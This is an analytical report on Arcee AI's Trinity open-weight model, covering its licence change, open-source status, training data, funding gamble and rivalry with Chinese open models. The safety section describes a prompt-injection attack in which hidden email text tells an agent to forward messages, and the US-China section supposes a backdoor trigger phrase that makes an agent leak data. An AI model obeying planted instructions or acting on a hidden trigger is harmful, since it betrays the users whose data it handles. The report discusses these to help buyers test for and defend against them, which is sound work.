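A second objection could apply even to users who never sue anyone. OpenMDW-1.1 makes the user "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the material. Pamela Chestek, also a lawyer, argued in *For Approval* as well (Chestek, 2026) that a court could read this as a duty, so that a user who doesn't clear those rights breaks the licence. Trinity's users can't identify its training data, so they can't clear the rights in it. Chestek imagined a developer facing a lawsuit over what a customer did with its model. To reduce its own liability, the developer tells the customer that the licence has ended, and the customer may lose its whole business.

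That outcome seems unlikely, because the sentence sits among the disclaimers and a court could easily read it as another one. Apache 2.0 has a similar sentence, which makes users responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate, but that is much harder to fail at. A company that plans to build its main product on Trinity could ask Arcee to confirm in writing that it doesn't treat the sentence as a condition.

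### Copies from before the change

Arcee AI writes that it has "updated previously released models" to the new licence, but doesn't mention copies that people already had. Those copies almost certainly keep their original terms, because the copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable. Anyone who downloaded Trinity-Large-Thinking in April or May can keep using it under Apache 2.0 and pass it on under the same terms. Dolan made a related argument that redistributing another person's MIT-licensed work under OpenMDW-1.1 can't take away the permission the original author gave.

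A company with an early copy should keep the licence file that came with it and record the download date and exact version. This matters most to companies that might sue over copyright. Hugging Face normally keeps earlier versions of a model's files, so a newcomer may still be able to download the version that Arcee offered under Apache 2.0. Arcee would have a weak case for applying the new terms to that version, but a newcomer relying on this should get legal advice.

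### The Open Source Initiative's review

The Linux Foundation submitted OpenMDW-1.1 on 13 August 2026. The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages for the rest of the month, most about this licence, but no decision.

By 24 August the review was moving towards the Initiative's committee and board. Dolan argued that the Open Source Definition, the Initiative's ten criteria for licences, doesn't restrict what kind of lawsuit may end a licence. The Initiative had also once approved a licence that ended after any claim of intellectual property infringement. Fontana answered that past approvals don't bind the Initiative, and that it can reject a licence that reviewers agree fails to provide software freedom, even if they can't identify a criterion it breaks. One reviewer, Simon Phipps, had already said that OpenMDW-1.1 fails to provide software freedom.

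The licence is valid whether or not the Initiative approves it, but companies and public bodies that allow only approved licences should check the Initiative's current list before adopting Trinity. An early copy under Apache 2.0 would meet their requirement, because that licence has been on the list for many years.

Their lawyers may have to study OpenMDW anyway. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a post from the licence's own project, counts 48 groups of models from 12 publishers under version 1.0 or 1.1. NVIDIA had put 19 models under version 1.1 by August.

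### Is it open source?

Even if the Initiative approves the licence, Trinity won't automatically count as open-source AI. The Initiative has a separate definition for AI systems, which concerns what a developer releases as well as the terms. It asks for three things:

| The definition asks for | What Arcee has released |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Weights at four stages of training |
| The complete code for training and running the system | Code for running the model. The Hugging Face page offers no training code |
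| Enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system | A technical report that describes the pretraining data in outline, but neither the corpus nor the recipe for the final post-training |

Trinity meets the first requirement and clearly fails the third. The definition requires developers to describe where all their training data came from and how they selected and processed it, though they don't have to publish all of it. Arcee would have to disclose much more to meet that standard.

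Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative asks for. Fontana assumed in *For Approval* that no model under OpenMDW would meet the Initiative's AI definition. That seems too sweeping, because a developer could also publish its data and training code under OpenMDW, although the licence doesn't require it.

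The looser usage, which counts any model that people can freely download, use and change as open source, has a decent argument behind it. Very few people could afford to repeat a pretraining run of 17 trillion tokens, and those who want to change the model's behaviour will normally start from the weights. The argument for the stricter definition is that people can use source code to find out why a program behaves as it does, but can't do the same with weights if they don't have the data. A bank that wants to know whether Trinity learned about lending from biased documents can only test the model's answers, because it can't see the documents.

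According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, many people use "open weights" for any model they can host themselves, regardless of the licence, so a buyer can't tell from the term what they are allowed to do. "Open weights under a permissive licence" describes Trinity accurately and doesn't imply that anyone can inspect the training data.

### Were copyrighted books left out?

In its April article, VentureBeat wrote that "tremendous effort" went into keeping copyrighted books and material with unclear licensing out of the training data, which would appeal to companies worried about intellectual property. The article doesn't attribute the claim to anyone at Arcee or DatologyAI, or explain how the material was excluded. The same passage also overstates the amount of synthetic data, putting it at half of the 20 trillion tokens, while the technical report gives a little over 8 trillion.

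The part about books could be true. According to the technical report, the text Arcee used to extend the context window included scanned books, but these may all have been out of copyright or licensed.

The claim that material with unclear licensing was excluded is hard to believe if taken literally. Much of the pretraining text came from the web, and VentureBeat itself mentions blogs among the sources that DatologyAI rewrote. A blog post is normally under copyright as soon as it is written, and most blogs have no licence that says what others may do with them. Excluding all such pages would leave very little of the web. Perhaps the team removed sites that had objected to AI training and known collections of pirated books, which would be worthwhile but is a much smaller claim.

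Rewritten pages still raise a copyright question. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a short textbook passage based on a blog post may be lawful, but a close paraphrase may not be. The company also had to copy the original page before a model could rewrite it.

Outsiders can't check the claim directly without the corpus, but they can test for memorised text. The published base models make this easier because they just continue a document. A researcher could give Trinity-Large-Base the first 200 words of many pages from a copyrighted novel and see whether it continues them word for word. If it did so for obscure pages, the book was very probably in the training data. Famous passages would be weaker evidence, because people quote them all over the web. A failure to continue the pages would prove very little, since models memorise only a small part of their training data, and rewriting makes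 exact memorisation even less likely.

Arcee also supplies the model "as is" under both licences, without promising that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. A buyer who needs protection against copyright claims would have to negotiate a separate contract in which Arcee agrees to cover their cost.

### The unnamed teachers

Arcee fine-tuned the Preview partly on synthetic instructions from stronger models that it has not named, and it has not described the reasoning model's data in any detail. This is awkward for customers who chose Trinity because their employers or clients rule out Chinese models. By 2025 many of the strongest open models were Chinese, and several had licences that allowed developers to train on their output. They would have been an obvious source of these instructions, though there is no direct evidence that Arcee used them.

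How much this matters depends on why the customer avoids Chinese models. Training on text from a Chinese model sends no data to China, but a model can learn its teacher's habits, such as declining to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or repeating the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. A buyer can test for this in an afternoon by asking Trinity a few dozen questions on such topics in English and Chinese. Subtler effects would be harder to find. If a contract forbids any use of Chinese models in a product's development, passing this test is not enough, and the buyer needs Arcee to provide a written list of the teacher models.

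If Arcee trained Trinity on output from American models, that could raise a different problem, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models. A breach would mainly be a matter between Arcee and the company concerned, but a careful buyer would still want to know about it.

### No safety results on the model's page

In September 2026, Arcee AI's Hugging Face page for the model included no safety evaluation. It had no figures for how often the model refuses harmful requests or how easily a user can talk it out of a refusal, and it didn't mention any safety training.

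The most important missing test for an agent is one for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will process. An email might contain white text with an instruction to forward the owner's last ten messages to a stranger. A chatbot that followed this instruction could only write a bad reply, but an agent with access to the mailbox could send the messages. Arcee promotes Trinity for sorting email in OpenClaw, so its users face this risk.

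Tau2 provides a little indirect evidence, because its agents have to refuse requests that break company policy, and Trinity did well on it. But the simulated customers make all their requests openly, and don't hide commands in a document or pretend to be the agent's owner.

A buyer can run a basic test by planting instructions in harmless emails and counting how often the agent obeys. An agent that obeys 2% of such instructions would still have a 13% chance of showing no failures in 100 emails ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). After $n$ attempts without a failure, the true rate is probably below $3/n$, so 300 clean attempts suggest a rate below 1%. Even at 1%, an inbox that received ten such emails a day would have a breach about every ten days. Real attackers also adapt their wording to whatever works. Limiting the agent's permissions, for example by having a person approve every outgoing message,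 is therefore safer than relying on a good test result.

Safety training would do little to stop deliberate misuse of open weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can remove refusals by fine-tuning the model, or start from TrueBase, which never had any safety training. Arcee can't withdraw existing copies or monitor how people use them. It matters more whether Trinity can give serious help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the page has no results on that either. Trinity's modest scores on coding and science suggest that stronger open models are a greater concern.

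### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of training computation to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. By the earlier estimate, Trinity's pretraining took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Trinity's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 13 times the threshold |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 13% of the threshold |
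| "Frontier model" under SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 1.3% of the threshold |

Post-training also counts, and probably added less than half of the pre-training computation, which would bring the total to at most about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should also count the computation used to generate synthetic data. Rewriting 8 trillion tokens takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token the rewriting model reads or writes. That model would have needed around 250 billion active parameters to push Trinity over the EU's higher threshold, which would make it implausibly expensive for this job.

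SB 53 therefore doesn't apply to Trinity, so Arcee doesn't have to publish a safety framework or a transparency report for it, or report safety incidents to the state. In the EU, Trinity isn't subject to the duties for models with systemic risk, which include testing the model against attacks and reporting serious incidents. But the Commission can place a smaller model in that category, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

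Trinity is still a general-purpose model under the AI Act, which applies to American companies that make their models available in Europe. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the detailed technical documentation that others do. PyTorch says the first version of OpenMDW was intended to qualify for this exemption, and the Act doesn't require the licence to be approved by the Open Source Initiative. Arcee must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for websites that have opted out of data mining, and must publish a summary of the training content.

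Companies that use the model have their own duties, regardless of its size. A European company that builds a customer service agent on Trinity must make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Fine-tuning the model rarely adds much to these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company takes on the duties of a model developer if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Trinity, that would mean training on well over 5 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as in Arcee's own fine-tuning set.

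The training summary could answer several of a buyer's questions. The Commission's template covers the main datasets, the most heavily used web domains (up to 1,000 for a small company) and the names of any commercially available models that generated synthetic training data. Those names should include the teacher models. Arcee's Hugging Face page neither contains nor links to such a summary, so a European buyer should ask Arcee for one before adopting the model.

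## Judging the decision to spend about half the company's capital

Arcee spent about $20 million on Trinity, roughly two-thirds of its cash and two-fifths of all the money it had raised. Several news stories say the whole sum went on one 33-day training run, which is almost certainly wrong. The spending was still a very large risk for a company of 30 people, and for months after the model came out it was unclear whether anyone would fund its next model.

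### Which figures fit together

In April, VentureBeat wrote that Arcee had committed $20 million, nearly half its total funding, to "a single 33-day training run". The Decoder gives about the same price for the run. But Arcee's January launch post, which Interconnects quotes, says the $20 million covers computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Arcee repeated this in September, saying the sum had paid for its whole 2025 lineup. The headline *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives the same count. The four models are probably AFM-4.5B, Nano, Mini and Large.

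The arithmetic supports Arcee. The final run used

$$2{,}048 \times 33 \times 24 \approx 1.62 \text{ million}$$

processor-hours, so $20 million for the run alone would mean about $12.30 an hour for each B300. Specialist cloud companies were probably charging around $4 to $6 an hour for large bookings of these processors in late 2025. The table shows how the money might have been divided at $5 an hour. The prices and salaries are assumptions, because Arcee's accounts give only the total.

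| Item | Amount | Assumed price | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 1.62 million B300-hours | $5 an hour | $8.1 |
| Ten days of failed runs, if these came on top | 0.49 million B300-hours | $5 an hour | $2.5 |
| Training Mini and Nano | 0.92 million hours on older processors | $3 an hour | $2.8 |
| Salaries for six months | 30 people | $250,000 a year each | $3.8 |
| Data, storage, post-training and everything else | | | about $3 |

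On these assumptions, paying $6.40 an hour for each B300 would have used up the whole budget and left nothing for data. The final run therefore probably took less than half of the $20 million.

About $3 million seems low for everything in the last row, which includes DatologyAI's work on trillions of tokens. DatologyAI may have charged Arcee less than its usual price, since Atkins told Interconnects that a successful model was good for DatologyAI too. A company without such a partner would probably pay more.

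The percentages also fit together, because they are shares of different amounts. Arcee had raised just under $50 million in total, and $20 million is about 40% of that, so "nearly half" is generous and "half" is too high. Dina reports that McQuade told Fortune Arcee had $30 million in the bank when it decided to build its own models. $20 million is 67% of that, which matches McQuade's statement that Arcee committed 65% to 70% of its capital.

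VentureBeat makes two smaller mistakes. It says a $24 million round in 2024 brought Arcee's total funding to just under $50 million. VentureBeat's *Small Language Models Rising as Arcee AI lands $24M Series A* (2024) mentions only one earlier round, of $5.5 million, for a total of $29.5 million. Most of the missing $20 million presumably came from a further round in mid-2025, led by the investment firms Prosperity7 and M12. VentureBeat also dates the commitment to early 2026, but Arcee had decided by July 2025 and was already training the model that December. 凤凰网科技, retelling the Wall Street Journal's report, says Arcee bet most of its remaining cash in late 2025, which fits that timeline.

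Arcee announced the $20 million figure in January, so it cannot include the last two months of work on Trinity-Large-Thinking. Arcee spent that money on Trinity Large and the Preview. If the 1,152 H100s used for the later post-training ran continuously for two months at $2.50 an hour each, they cost about $4 million more, though the real figure was probably lower.

### Why Arcee wanted its own model

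Arcee's old business relied on other companies' models, and Atkins said the appeal of pretraining was control. If Arcee trained its own models and failed, it would be through its own fault and not because another company stopped publishing models.

The old business also had trouble growing. Each customer needed help from the same few researchers, and according to Atkins, Arcee could not have built Trinity while serving ten customers at once. Hosting also varied by customer, depending on which cloud company each already had a contract with. Atkins worried that Arcee would turn into a consultancy.

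Arcee had already tried charging for its software and models directly. Its licence for AFM-4.5B required larger companies to pay, with a threshold that Atkins remembered as about $1.7 million in annual revenue. It tried something similar with MergeKit, its popular tool for combining models. Customers had little reason to pay thousands of dollars for it when one of their researchers could rebuild it in a week, so Arcee went back to free licences for both. Atkins came to see open releases as marketing for paid work, and said nobody would care about Arcee without them.

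Large models offered another way to earn money. TBPN Digest's *Arcee AI launches 400B parameter sovereign US language model* (2026) explains that the biggest open models are too expensive for most people to run themselves, so the developer can give away the weights and sell tools and services around them. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had already built products this way. But any other company can host the same weights without having paid to train them.

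Atkins nevertheless expected the best long-term returns to come from small models, because they save customers so much money. The large model would help make them through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". The student can copy text the teacher has written, or it can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

$$L = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

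Here $p_i$ is the probability the teacher gives to token $i$, $q_i$ is the student's, and training reduces $L$, which is zero when the two probabilities match for every token. The student learns more this way than by copying written examples. If the teacher gives two words nearly equal probability, the student learns about both, while a written example contains only one.

Atkins gave the example of a company that finds Trinity Large excellent at processing invoices but does not want to host it. Arcee could use the large model to produce training material that teaches Mini to do the same job. At 16 bits per parameter, Mini's weights take up about 52 GB, compared with 797 GB for Large, so Mini can run on a single processor.

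A company can make good small models using a teacher that someone else trained, although VentureBeat concludes that companies usually have to train a huge model first. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120B under a permissive licence in the summer of 2025, before Arcee spent most of the money. The model was American, so it should have suited customers who ruled out Chinese models, and it later scored slightly higher than Trinity-Large-Thinking on Artificial Analysis's index. Arcee could have used it as a teacher, or adapted it to keep its old business going.

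Arcee had reasons not to build on gpt-oss-120B. OpenAI released the model only in post-trained form, which makes it harder to adapt, and had not committed to releasing a successor. Atkins also argued that knowing exactly what data a model was trained on late in pretraining helps Arcee choose the data for customising it. These are decent reasons for wanting to own a base model eventually, but weaker reasons for spending two-thirds of the company's cash on one within six months.

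### How little room there was for failure

"I bet the company on it," McQuade told Fortune, according to Dina. After spending the $20 million, Arcee had about $10 million left and had dropped most of the work that brought in revenue. On the assumptions in the table, a second 33-day run would have cost about $8 million before salaries. Arcee could hardly have afforded that, and a second failure would have left it close to insolvent.

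The collapse of the experts nearly tested this. Each failed run took about two days and, at $5 per GPU-hour, cost around half a million dollars. Testing the six changes separately would have required at least six more runs, taking 12 days and costing about $3 million, so it was sensible to make all six at once.

Arcee was short of time as well as money. Atkins told VentureBeat that a new generation of models would have come out before training on older processors finished. Older processors rent for less, so the total cost might have been similar despite the longer training. The B300s mainly saved time, but Arcee had to rely on hardware that still had bugs.

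In the same interview, Atkins said that constraints are "extremely important for creativity". That may be true of the design, which achieves a lot with 13 billion active parameters, but the constraints also cut short the Preview's post-training.

A failed run would probably not have closed the company immediately. Salaries for 30 people at the assumed rate come to $7.5 million a year, so $10 million would have lasted more than a year without another large training run. Arcee would have had Mini and Nano to show, and it knew how to sell customisation. But it would have been returning to a business McQuade considered unsustainable, with much less money and after turning customers away.

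### The refusals and the September round

The successful training run did not bring in money quickly. McQuade had said in January that Arcee needed to raise more, and AI CERTs reported that the company was looking for $200 million to build a trillion-parameter model. By August, he was telling the Wall Street Journal that almost every leading venture firm had turned Arcee down. He had expected more interest, but met doubt and distrust.

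凤凰网科技, citing the Journal's report, says many investors doubted that a company could earn real revenue from a model it gives away. Others did not want to harm their existing investments by backing Arcee. Joe Floyd of Emergence Capital, an early backer who helped Arcee raise money, kept hearing from investors that Arcee's success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI.

The second reason is plausible, since those two companies and xAI took almost two-thirds of the $255.5 billion that AI startups raised in the first quarter of 2026. But Floyd's firm had money in Arcee, and investors often give a polite excuse when they don't like a business. Some investors did back open models, since Reflection raised more than $2 billion before it released its first one. Arcee had already trained and released a large model, but that evidently wasn't enough to persuade most investors.

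The refusals and the eventual success were probably part of the same fundraising effort, because the Journal had already mentioned a round that Arcee expected to close soon. Arcee announced the round on 16 September. Vista Equity Partners, Cambium Capital and Emergence Capital led it, and AI10 Ventures, Hitachi, IAG, M12 (Microsoft's venture fund), P7 and Wipro also took part. Arcee did not disclose the amount, but a source told Fortune it was at least $150 million, at a valuation of $1 billion before the new money, up from $240 million previously. At those figures, the new shares would be about 13% of the company.

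At least three of the nine investors had backed Arcee before, namely Emergence, M12 and P7 (presumably Prosperity7). Existing investors know a company better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when a higher valuation makes their existing shares worth more. The valuation is more convincing because Vista and Cambium, which do not appear in the earlier rounds described here, helped lead the new round.

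M12 and Prosperity7 also seem to have accepted a large change of plan, since both invested again after it. When they led the 2025 round, Arcee AI said it would use the money to bring agent software, safety filters and other products to paying customers, and to fund sales partnerships around the world. Arcee then spent most of its cash on pretraining.

Arcee may have had little time before it ran out of money. If it had $10 million in January, spent up to $4 million on the reasoning model's post-training, and paid $600,000 a month in salaries, then without other income it would have had only about $1 million to $2 million left by September.

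### Looking for revenue

Arcee does not seem to have published revenue figures, but its prices and traffic allow a rough estimate of what the model earned. Less than three weeks after its release, Trinity-Large-Thinking had generated about 81 billion tokens on Kilo Code and OpenClaw combined. Even if customers had paid the April output price of $0.90 per million for every token, the revenue would have been about $73,000. At that rate, earning back $20 million would take roughly 16 years, not counting the cost of the processors that ran the model.

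Sales on OpenRouter were tiny by autumn. Even the busiest day's tokens were worth at most about $340 at August's output price. The Preview had much more traffic but was free. The 3.37 trillion tokens from its first two months would have been worth about $840,000 at August's input price, but most of those users would probably have gone elsewhere if Arcee had charged them.

These sums leave out Arcee's own service and any private contracts, which could be worth far more. Arcee began working with the US Department of Energy on a science model in July 2026. AI Engineer's *Local Models* mentions a multi-million-dollar partnership that made Hugging Face the exclusive home for Arcee's models and data. The profile doesn't specify which company pays, so the partnership could be an expense for Arcee.

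McQuade summed up the plan in January as "if you build it, they will come". Many users came, but there is no good evidence yet that they pay, so the investors in September were probably paying for a team that had shown it could train a large model, and for the customers it might win later.

### Was it a good bet?

A simple calculation shows how likely success had to be for the gamble to make sense. Let $V_0$ be the company's value without the bet, $V_s$ its value after a success and $V_f$ its value after a failure. The bet raises the expected value if the probability of success is higher than

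$$p = \frac{V_0 - V_f}{V_s - V_f}$$

With $240 million for $V_0$, $1 billion for $V_s$ and a guess of $40 million for $V_f$, this is 200/960, or about 21%. If the founders could reasonably expect a success to be worth only $500 million, the figure rises to 43%. If a success was worth $1 billion but the old business was fading and worth only $120 million, the figure falls to 8%.

To succeed, Arcee had to train the model and then persuade someone to fund the company. If it had a 60% chance of training the model, it needed about a 35% chance of raising the money afterwards to have a 21% chance overall. Those odds don't seem unreasonable for the summer of 2025. But the valuations are only rough guides, because they are negotiated prices and investors were paying more for AI companies in general by 2026.

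Arcee managed the technical risk quite well. It trained three smaller models first and could have stopped if any of them had gone badly. It managed the financial risk much less well, giving up most of its revenue, keeping too little cash for a second attempt and overestimating how much venture firms would want to invest. Keeping two or three paying customers, or raising more before the run, would have made the months after January far safer.

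Arcee could also have trained a smaller model. Training one with 5.1 billion active parameters, the same number as gpt-oss-120B, on the same 17 trillion tokens would have taken about 40% of the computation, or 13 days on the cluster. That would have left time for failed runs, controlled tests and more post-training. But a second American model of that size would have attracted less attention, which Arcee badly needed from investors. On balance, the large model was a defensible choice, though it depended more on investors' reaction than on any customer's need.

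The risk also looked different for investors and employees. A venture fund with dozens of companies can accept a one-in-four chance of a large gain because one success pays for several failures, but an employee has only one job. Nathan Lambert, who conducted the Interconnects interview, warned that at AI startups in "the one to two billion range" without obvious traction, employees carry the risk and may end up with nothing. Arcee is now in that range. Investors commonly have the right to be repaid first when a company is sold, so a disappointing sale could leave little for the staff.

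Arcee's success doesn't show how likely another company would be to succeed by copying it. The public accounts of collapsing experts come from teams that recovered, such as Arcee and the makers of Laguna M.1. A startup that ran out of money after ten bad days would have had no model to launch and little reason to publish a report, so nobody knows how many such startups there were. Arcee spent $20 million on one attempt that worked. If only half of such attempts succeed, investors would spend an average of about $40 million per successful model.

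## Judging the claim to be an American answer to China's open models

Trinity was one of very few large open models that an American company had trained from scratch. But it was not the strongest open model outside China in April 2026, and Chinese models beat it on most of Arcee's own tests. Much larger American companies have since published stronger open models, but the best one in December was still Chinese.

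### How Chinese laboratories took the lead

Until 2025, Meta's Llama was the usual starting point for developers who wanted an open model. VentureBeat dates Meta's retreat to April of that year, when Llama 4 met a mixed reception and reports of quality problems and manipulated benchmarks. By then, Chinese open models had taken the lead in quality. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 open language models, dates the change to December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 overtook the best American open model on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous replies. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, released in September 2024, had already begun to replace Llama as the model developers chose to fine-tune.

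Several months later, in late July 2025, total downloads of Chinese models since November 2023 passed those of American models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. About 70% of new fine-tuned versions were by then based on Chinese models. Among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter each month, Chinese models' share of tokens had risen from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

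Part of the explanation is that Chinese laboratories made their models cheap to run and easy to adopt. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* summarises a Stanford analysis that credits efficient mixture-of-experts designs, which the laboratories turned to after American export controls cut them off from the best processors. The laboratories also dropped earlier limits on commercial use and adopted licences such as Apache 2.0. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, also cites low prices and describes a feedback loop in which wide use helps developers improve the models, which then attract more users.

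The download totals are weaker evidence about models like Trinity than they seem. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads by March, so all other Chinese models had only about 210 million, far fewer than the American ones. Most downloads are also of small models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report, puts models with more than 100 billion parameters at 1% of downloads.

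The comparison is less one-sided for large models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with what is normal for its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the normal number, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had well below it. American companies could evidently still find users for a good large open model.

Nathan Lambert, who also conducted the January interview with Arcee, campaigns for American open models and has been a paid adviser to the company since June 2026, according to a disclosure in his newsletter, Interconnects. In Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), he says he took on such work to learn more, and calls Arcee a "no-nonsense player". His download figures predate the arrangement, and other counts also show China leading. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 41% of a year's downloads to Chinese models, and The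 Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the US among popular new models. His later opinions on whether companies like Arcee can succeed deserve a little more caution.

### Why some buyers want an American model

Lambert wrote in 2025 that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek. Arcee's founders said the same of their own customers. Neither gives a count, and there is good evidence that many other companies don't mind using Chinese models. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Sequoia Capital says it thinks most American AI startups use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products. The demand for an American alternative is probably real but concentrated in banks, government suppliers and other organisations with strict rules.

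Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) makes the company's fullest case. A bank, hospital or national laboratory may need to keep one version of a model for years, retrain it for a narrow field and run it without sending sensitive data anywhere. These needs are good reasons to want open weights, but Kimi or GLM would meet all of them. The argument for an American model in particular is that it also matters who trained the model and which country's laws apply to that company.

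The usual reply to privacy concerns about Chinese open models is convincing, because a company that runs Kimi on its own server sends nothing to Moonshot. The legal risk comes from using a service hosted in China. Arcee seems to agree, since all six models on its own price list in November were Chinese.

The reply is weaker for agents. A model that can read a mailbox and send email could leak data by itself if someone had trained it to do so whenever it met a certain rare phrase. A buyer could test the model for months without coming across the phrase. Nobody seems to have shown that a leading Chinese model contains such a trigger, though, and an American model trained on text from the web could contain one too. The risk is therefore a reason for caution with any model whose training data is secret, including Trinity, and restricting what the agent may do protects the buyer wherever the model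 was made.

Political content is easier to check. Chinese developers must follow their government's rules on subjects such as Taiwan, and their models' answers often reflect this. Such answers would matter a lot to a newspaper or a school, but hardly at all to a company that wants its software tests repaired. Anyone with the weights can also train the behaviour away, at least partly.

Chinese companies could also stop releasing open models. VentureBeat wrote in April that Alibaba and Z.ai, the company behind GLM, were moving towards proprietary products, and that key people had left the Qwen team. But Chinese laboratories went on publishing strong open models for the rest of the year. American supply has not been more dependable, as Llama showed, and Arcee itself stopped hosting Trinity within about seven months. A buyer who has downloaded the weights can keep using them if a company in either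 country withdraws its model, but may fall behind as newer models come out.

American users also faced the risk that their own government would ban Chinese weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have forced many startups to switch models, so a usable American backup has some value even to a company that prefers Kimi. Arcee AI says restrictions "can help at the margins" but better American models would be a more lasting solution, and it would profit from either.

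Officials also have a wider concern about industrial strength, which running the weights locally doesn't address. If the world's developers build on Qwen, their tools, habits and improvements favour Alibaba's next model. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen in March. By December, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) put the number above 170,000. Only a model that many people choose to build on would address this concern, and Trinity had fewer than 4,000 monthly downloads in September.

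### Was it the strongest open model outside China?

Atkins limited the claim to "many axes", so no single result can refute it. It was wrong as a claim about general ability, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index. By then, gpt-oss-120B was eight months old, and it is less than a third of Trinity's size.

Trinity performed about as well as gpt-oss-120B on agent work in Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Gemma solved more than twice as many tasks as Trinity, with about a thirteenth as many parameters. Google released Gemma in the same week as Trinity, so Atkins may not have known about it when he wrote the launch post. But anyone who chose Trinity that month because they thought it was the best American open model would have done better with Gemma, which also fits on a single processor.

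Trinity's standing against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Mistral's largest open model is less clear. Those comparisons would affect its rank but not the verdict, because Gemma alone disproves the claim for general ability. Arcee can still cite Trinity's good results on PinchBench and Tau2, but the company's launch table leaves out every other Western open model.

华尔街见闻 reports that Hugging Face lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Trinity Large and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the main original large American models. VentureBeat describes Nemotron as "fine-tuned and post-trained Qwen variants", which would make Trinity's position look much stronger but is wrong about the current generation. The confusion may come from earlier models that Nvidia built on Qwen and released under the Nemotron name, such as OpenReasoning-Nemotron.

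That list is short, and being on it supports Arcee's claim better than any of its scores do. Hugging Face found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular hardware. It also says that in five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The monthly figures must leave out Trinity, which has three times as many parameters and came out in January and April.

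Originality is also a matter of degree. Sequoia Capital cites Inkling as a model that a Western company pretrained independently but then trained partly on synthetic data from a Chinese model. Arcee has not named Trinity's teacher models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same is true of Trinity.

Trinity was clearly behind the Chinese models of the time. On six of the nine tests in Arcee's table, at least one of the three Chinese models beat it. All three beat it on IFBench, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, and in Vals AI's Terminal-Bench runs. Size doesn't explain this, since MiniMax-M2.7 uses fewer active parameters than Trinity.

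### The field in December 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro now leads the open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale designed to stay the same over time. On 3 December, Kimi scored 337 and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323. The best closed model available to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Closed models had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier, so the best American open model was about three months behind the Chinese one.

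Interconnects considers six months a short lag by American standards. Its *8 plots that explain the state of open models* suggested that the US could have the smartest open models again in 2026. The US has come close, with less than a month of 2026 left.

Amazon (2026) published a comparison of eight open models when it released Ergo on 1 December. The table below shows the results of three of the tests. The scores for AutomationBench-AA, which covers office tasks, come from an independent leaderboard. Amazon ran the two coding tests itself.

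| Model | Developer | AutomationBench-AA | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 73.3 | 77.9 | 63.3 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 70.0 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 62.2 | 69.5 | 36.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 57.8 | 59.1 | 30.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 49.7 | 56.6 | 5.1 |
| Beam | Reflection, US | 48.5 | 42.0 | 4.5 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 45.6 | 67.3 | 12.9 |
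| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

Amazon has a stake in these results, but its scores for rivals look fair. 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face's report, gives GLM-5.3 a DeepSWE score of 69%, almost the same as Amazon's figure. Kimi also beats Ergo on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's full table.

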